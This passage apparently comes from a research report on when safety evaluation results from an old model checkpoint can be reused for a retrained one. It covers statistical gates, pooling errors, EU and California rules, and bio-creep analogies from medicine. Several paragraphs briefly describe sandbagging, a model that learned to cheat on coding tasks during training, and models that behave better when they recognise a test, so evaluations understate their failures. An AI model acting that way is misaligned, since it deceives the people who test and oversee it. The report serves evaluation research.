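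The 21% is probably too high, because Cacioli applied one noise estimate to all questions, including the many that a model always got right or always got wrong. As a result, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable, but for a question that both versions answer correctly half the time, chance alone produces a shift that large about 50% of the time.

Xu and Wu used a stricter method. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a change only if it was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. In all nine comparisons, some questions reliably improved and others reliably got worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, with the new model reliably better on 11.3% of the prompts but reliably worse on 8.3%. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance would produce, they found almost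 none.

The results also depended on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under scoring that tolerated small formatting differences. A gate could therefore pass or fail the same pair of models depending on whether formatting errors count as failures.

### What an average gate can miss

Flips do not bias a pooled failure rate if the test prompts match the population the limit covers, but they matter when the mix of requests in actual use is different. Suppose half of the test prompts ask for medical advice and half for legal advice. The old checkpoint fails 0% of the medical prompts and 6% of the legal ones, while the new one fails 6% and 0%. Both average 3%, so a gate that compares the averages finds no difference. If 90% of real requests are medical, the old checkpoint fails 0.6% of the time and the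 new one 5.4%, which is over the limit.

A gate that compares whole distributions, such as one based on the maximum mean discrepancy, might not detect this swap. If it uses only the outcomes, it compares two samples that each contain 3% failures. Even if it uses each prompt's failure rate, it compares two identical distributions, with half of the prompts at 0% and half at 6%. To detect the swap, the gate has to compare outcomes together with prompt type, or compare the checkpoints on each prompt separately.

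A distributional gate is more useful than a pass/fail gate for changes in severity, because a pass/fail gate counts mild and severe failures the same, while a distributional gate on toxicity scores, for example, could tell them apart. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the models' answers that fulfilled requests for hate speech. After fine-tuning on one of the datasets, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average and more variable in toxicity, while the Llama model's average toxicity changed less.

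Combining several behaviours into one score can also hide changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour after fully harmful training. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share for resource-seeking fell by about 18 points. A separate gate for each behaviour would show this drop, but each gate would have fewer prompts and so would be harder to pass.

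The pattern of items a model passes and fails can also help identify it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted statistical models of these patterns to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They report that the patterns can reveal when a provider has changed the model behind an interface, and can expose simple cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Such a check could supplement a gate, but it still depends on which questions the benchmarks include.

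### Behaviour outside the test

A gate can only compare behaviour that its prompts elicit. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. Further safety training on chat prompts made its behaviour look acceptable in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A gate based on chat prompts could have passed that model, and pooling more chat results would not have revealed the problem.

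A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's prompts 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Drift was no larger or smaller on the resource-seeking questions that looked most like tests than on the others. This is some reassurance that recognising a test does not distort measurements of accidental drift, but Kaplan did not test models that deliberately hide drift.

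Reusing old prompts can make a new model more likely to recognize the test. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety experiments, proposed rerunning published experiments on each new model. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that newer models were trained on descriptions of some of these experiments and become suspicious when they encounter the same scenario. New, private prompts reduce this risk, but the developer then has to run the old checkpoint on them too to keep the paired comparison.

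Suppose a retrained model fails 5% of requests it takes to be real, but never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the evaluation prompts, its measured failure rate is 3%, the same as the old checkpoint's. The gate has no difference to detect, and running more prompts of the same kind would only measure the misleading 3% more precisely.

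## Do developers and regulators already reuse results, and what happens over many updates?

There seems to be no published case of a developer using test-then-pool on model checkpoints. Researchers have measured how much fine-tuning and updates change real models, but nobody appears to have checked the error rates of a gate between checkpoints on real ones. Those error rates, such as the 25% false clearance rate with a 3-point margin, were calculated for a hypothetical developer.

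*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reuses results differently, by predicting a new model's benchmark scores from the scores of older models and a few of the new model's own. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12 points with one known score and 3.7 points with ten. For GPT-4.1, it was 7.3 points with one and 2.4 with ten. These predictions could help a developer decide which evaluations to run first, but even with ten known scores, the median error for both models was larger than a 2-point margin.

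### Reuse by argument

In October 2025, OpenAI described two models that it had fine-tuned from its open-weight gpt-oss models to label content using a policy the user supplies. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), this training added no biological or cybersecurity data. For the new models, OpenAI therefore reused its earlier estimates of the worst-case risks of releasing gpt-oss, without a statistical test.

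The argument is fairly strong here because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a worst-case estimate for gpt-oss already has to allow for further training, including by people who want to cause harm. The argument would be much weaker for a measured failure rate, because training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others.

OpenAI tested both models' refusals again instead of using the argument, even though it does not recommend the models for chat. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer in five of the 11 categories of OpenAI's harder test set.

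| Category | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 5.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% | 16.5% |
| Threatening hate | 10.2% | 17.2% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| Violent illicit acts | 18.3% | 20.8% | 25.6% | 34.3% |
| Personal data | 11.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Sexual content about minors | 3.3% | 5.5% | 13.4% | 3.3% |

OpenAI calls the declines minor, but the larger model's failure rate rose by more than 2 points in seven of the 11 categories and fell by more than 2 points in one. The report gives no sample sizes for these scores, so chance may explain some of the changes. Still, a developer who reused the old refusal results would have reported a 5% failure rate on self-harm intent for a model that failed 13.6% of the time when tested.

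Reuse can also happen by default. According to Second Look Research, nobody reruns some important safety experiments on the newest models, although developers and outside evaluators do run the most useful standard evaluations. Anyone who cites the old findings for a new model has no test or argument about training to justify doing so. The group estimates that rerunning a paper's experiments costs up to $5,000 in most cases, once it has working code. At that price, getting a fresh result is usually better than using a gate to decide whether the old one can be pooled.

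### What the rules require after a change

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Providers who sign the Code commit to a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They don't have to repeat parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate", but the Code sets no statistical test for deciding which parts qualify.

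Signatories must also update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The Code gives the example of further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must complete a new full assessment and update the report before the release.

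The closest thing to a gate is the Code's category of "similarly safe or safer models". It applies separately to each risk.

| Part of an equivalence gate | Closest provision in the Code |
|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | A "safe reference model", which the developer knows well and has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptably risky |
| Margin | Benchmark scores no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", and no known differences likely to increase the risk materially |
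| Allowance for sampling error | A "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty |
| Cap on false passes | None |

This comparison is one-sided because the benchmarks measure capabilities, so only a higher score counts against the new model. The developer must also consider evidence that a statistical gate does not use, including new ways the model could cause harm and differences in its design and safeguards.

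The statistical part can be read in two ways. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a 400-question benchmark and the new model scores 63% on a separate sample of 400. The standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, so a lenient reader could call the scores equal within the margin of error. This reading amounts to a difference gate, which is easier to pass with fewer questions. A strict reader would note that the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true increase is 8.7 points, and would ask the developer to show that an increase of that size is negligible. The requirement of a wide safety margin for uncertainty favours the strict reading.

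Passing exempts the developer from outside checks but does not let it pool results. The developer need not hire independent evaluators before release or give them access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that otherwise apply to its most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also need not publish a summary of its report. A false pass therefore leaves the developer's own evaluations in place but makes outsiders less likely to find mistakes in them.

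California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no margin or test for deciding whether a modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a developer retrains a model ten times, and each version fails 0.5 percentage points more often than the one before. Each increase is well within a 2-point margin, but if the first model fails 3% of the time, the fourth update reaches the 5% limit and the tenth fails 8% of the time.

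A gate that compares each version with its predecessor has a moving reference. Write $p_k$ for the failure rate after $k$ updates and $M$ for the margin. If every step stays within the margin, the total change can still be almost $k$ times as large:

$$p_k - p_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - p_{i-1}) < kM.$$

Ten permitted steps could add up to nearly 20 points. With a fixed reference, the developer compares every version with the first one, which limits the total permitted change to $p_k - p_0 < M$. In the example, the fourth update is 2 points worse than the original. From that update on, a gate that keeps to its 5% level would pass each version at most 5% of the time.

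Pooling makes the moving reference more dangerous. Suppose the developer starts with 2,000 results on the first model, grades 400 new prompts for each update, and adds those results to the archive whenever the update passes the gate. A difference gate that compares each version only with its predecessor would pass each of these updates more than 90% of the time. The table shows the expected pooled failure rate if every update passes.

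| Update | True failure rate | Expected pooled failure rate | Highest pooled rate that clears the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 5% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 6% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The eighth update fails 7% of the time, but a test using the whole archive would still clear it more often than not. A test using only the update's own 400 results would almost never clear it. The results differ because the archive combines data from nine models, most of which were safer than the one the developer wants to release.

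The EU Code lets a model serve as the reference for the next one if it has completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its report delivered to the EU's AI Office. Requiring an acceptable result each time gives some protection against accumulated change, provided the developer bases that judgement on evidence about the new model. Any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also be a reference without such an assessment, if the other two conditions hold.

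### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual loss "bio-creep". It can arise from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by less than a set margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example with four treatments, each tested against the one before, in which the last is 40% less effective than the original standard. Patients who switch treatments during a trial worsen the problem by making the groups' results more similar. If 10% of patients switch, the chance of accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

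*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of drug trials to estimate how often they lead to the approval of an ineffective drug. Each chain began with a trial of one drug against a placebo, followed by ten trials of new drugs against the current standard. A new drug had to keep at least half of the standard's effect. When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, bio-creep was rare. At least one ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of chains, and in most settings in fewer than 2%.

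Approving an ineffective drug became much more common when conditions changed. When the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily from 95% to 45% over the chain, up to 16.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug. Larger trials reduced the worst figure only to 10.2%. The standard drug no longer worked as well as it had in its own trial, so a new drug could match it and still do very little. Evaluators face the same problem if the prompts, the grader or the users change between checkpoints.

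The source of the new drugs also mattered. In most of the simulations, their average effect stayed the same throughout the chain. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also ran a version in which it was set slightly below the effect of whichever drug was then the standard. This version is closer to model development, because each checkpoint starts from the one before it. In one setting, it raised the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23%, even with the correct analysis. The worst results came from analyses that treated the standard drug's estimated effect as exact, with up to 48% of chains approving an ineffective drug.

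A margin that is too wide doesn't prevent this. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, points out that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. Developers who want to save on evaluations have the same incentive. In a discussion of migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on how well the original comparator did against a placebo. For a threshold claim, the limit can serve as a similar fixed reference, as long as the developer tests each version against it using only new results.

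### Update policies for medical software

Manufacturers can change software much more often than drugs. The FDA has traditionally approved medical software that uses machine learning only in a "locked" form, so every update needed a separate review. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree in advance on the changes they planned and how they would check them, but it did not specify the checks. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several possible checks in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

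Their models classify patients as having a disease or not. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a model identifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it identifies as healthy. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one of these measures and worsens neither by 5 points or more. The policies differ mainly in what they compare the update with.

| Policy | Comparison | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly get worse | Final sensitivity when proposals rise and fall |
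|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Moving reference | Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Fixed reference | First version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Error budget | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the approved model on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so two successive updates left the model 1.25 points worse on both. With the moving reference, about nine updates were approved and the model lost about 7 points on both measures, compared with only about 1 point with the fixed reference.

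In the second simulation, the proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The fixed-reference policy did badly, approving more than 40 updates, because once the models had improved, a proposal much worse than the current model could still beat the original. The moving-reference policy rejected most of the bad proposals because its reference had kept up with the improvements. A developer whose model has improved from a 3% to a 1% failure rate would have the same problem with a fixed reference. A 2-point margin around the original would let the failure rate rise to almost 5%.

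The error-budget policy did well in both simulations because an update had to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. It tests the update against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. It also limits the significance levels $\alpha_i$ of all tests within a recent window:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{window}} \alpha_i \le 0.2.$$

This caps the expected number of bad approvals in the window at 0.2. Each proposal uses part of that budget, which becomes available again when the proposal's tests leave the window. It also slows improvement. When every proposal was 4 points better than the approved model on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the moving reference.

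Feng, Emerson and Simon test each proposal only on newly collected data, so their policy does not pool old and new results. The guarantee also relies on the ranking of models staying fairly stable. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, the error-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise points out that earlier methods of this kind control errors only if the data come from one unchanging distribution.

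The budget can't cover an unlimited number of updates either. If the window never closes, the developer has only one budget and can approve almost nothing after using it up. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles updates in between.

### Twenty gates

Even a single update may need many gates, because a developer who wants to reuse results on 20 behaviours has to check each one. Suppose all 20 have drifted by exactly the margin and each gate wrongly passes 5% of the time. If the gates are independent, the chance of at least one false reuse is

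$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

A gate on an unchanged behaviour cannot cause false reuse, so if only five of the behaviours have drifted that far, the chance of false reuse is 23%. The same calculation applies to a single gate repeated over 20 updates.

Running each gate at the 0.25% level keeps the total chance at or below 5%, even if the gates are not independent. But the cut-off is then the margin minus 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645, so an equivalence gate would need about twice as much data to pass an unchanged behaviour 80% of the time.

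Alternatively, the developer could pool nothing unless all 20 gates pass. If any behaviour has drifted by the margin or more, the chance of pooling is then at most 5%, without making the gates stricter. But if each gate passes an unchanged behaviour 90% of the time and the gates are independent, a completely unchanged model passes all 20 only 12% of the time. The EU Code similarly requires a model to stay level with its reference on every relevant benchmark.

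### Choosing the checkpoint that passed

Developers often save many checkpoints and release one that did well in testing. Suppose ten candidates each have a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 400 prompts. If passing means 12 failures or fewer, each candidate has a 3.6% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 31%. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to fail the same prompts, so the real chance would probably be lower, but still above 3.6%.

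Selection also makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. The best-scoring of the ten would have about 13 failures on average, or 3.3%, although its true failure rate is 5%. Keeping only that checkpoint's results hides the worse luck of the other nine.

Those results then become the old results for the next retraining. Suppose the next checkpoint also fails 5% of the time, so there is no drift. The pooled test allows up to 29 failures in 800 prompts. The old sample has 13, so the new checkpoint passes if it has 16 or fewer, which has a 21% chance of happening. A difference gate would not prevent this, because a new sample with close to 16 failures looks similar to the old one.

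Everson-Stewart and Emerson found a similar effect in drug trials. When chance inflated the first drug's estimated effect, every later drug could pass more easily. In the one setting they examined in detail, the first drug's estimated effect averaged 0.66 on a logarithmic scale in chains that later approved an ineffective drug, compared with 0.55 in the other chains.

Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes this bias if the developer reuses only the second set of results. It doesn't remove the effect of training towards the test. If developers train a model on prompts similar to those it failed, the model may improve only on that kind of prompt. Detecting this requires a different kind of evaluation that played no part in training the model or choosing the checkpoint.
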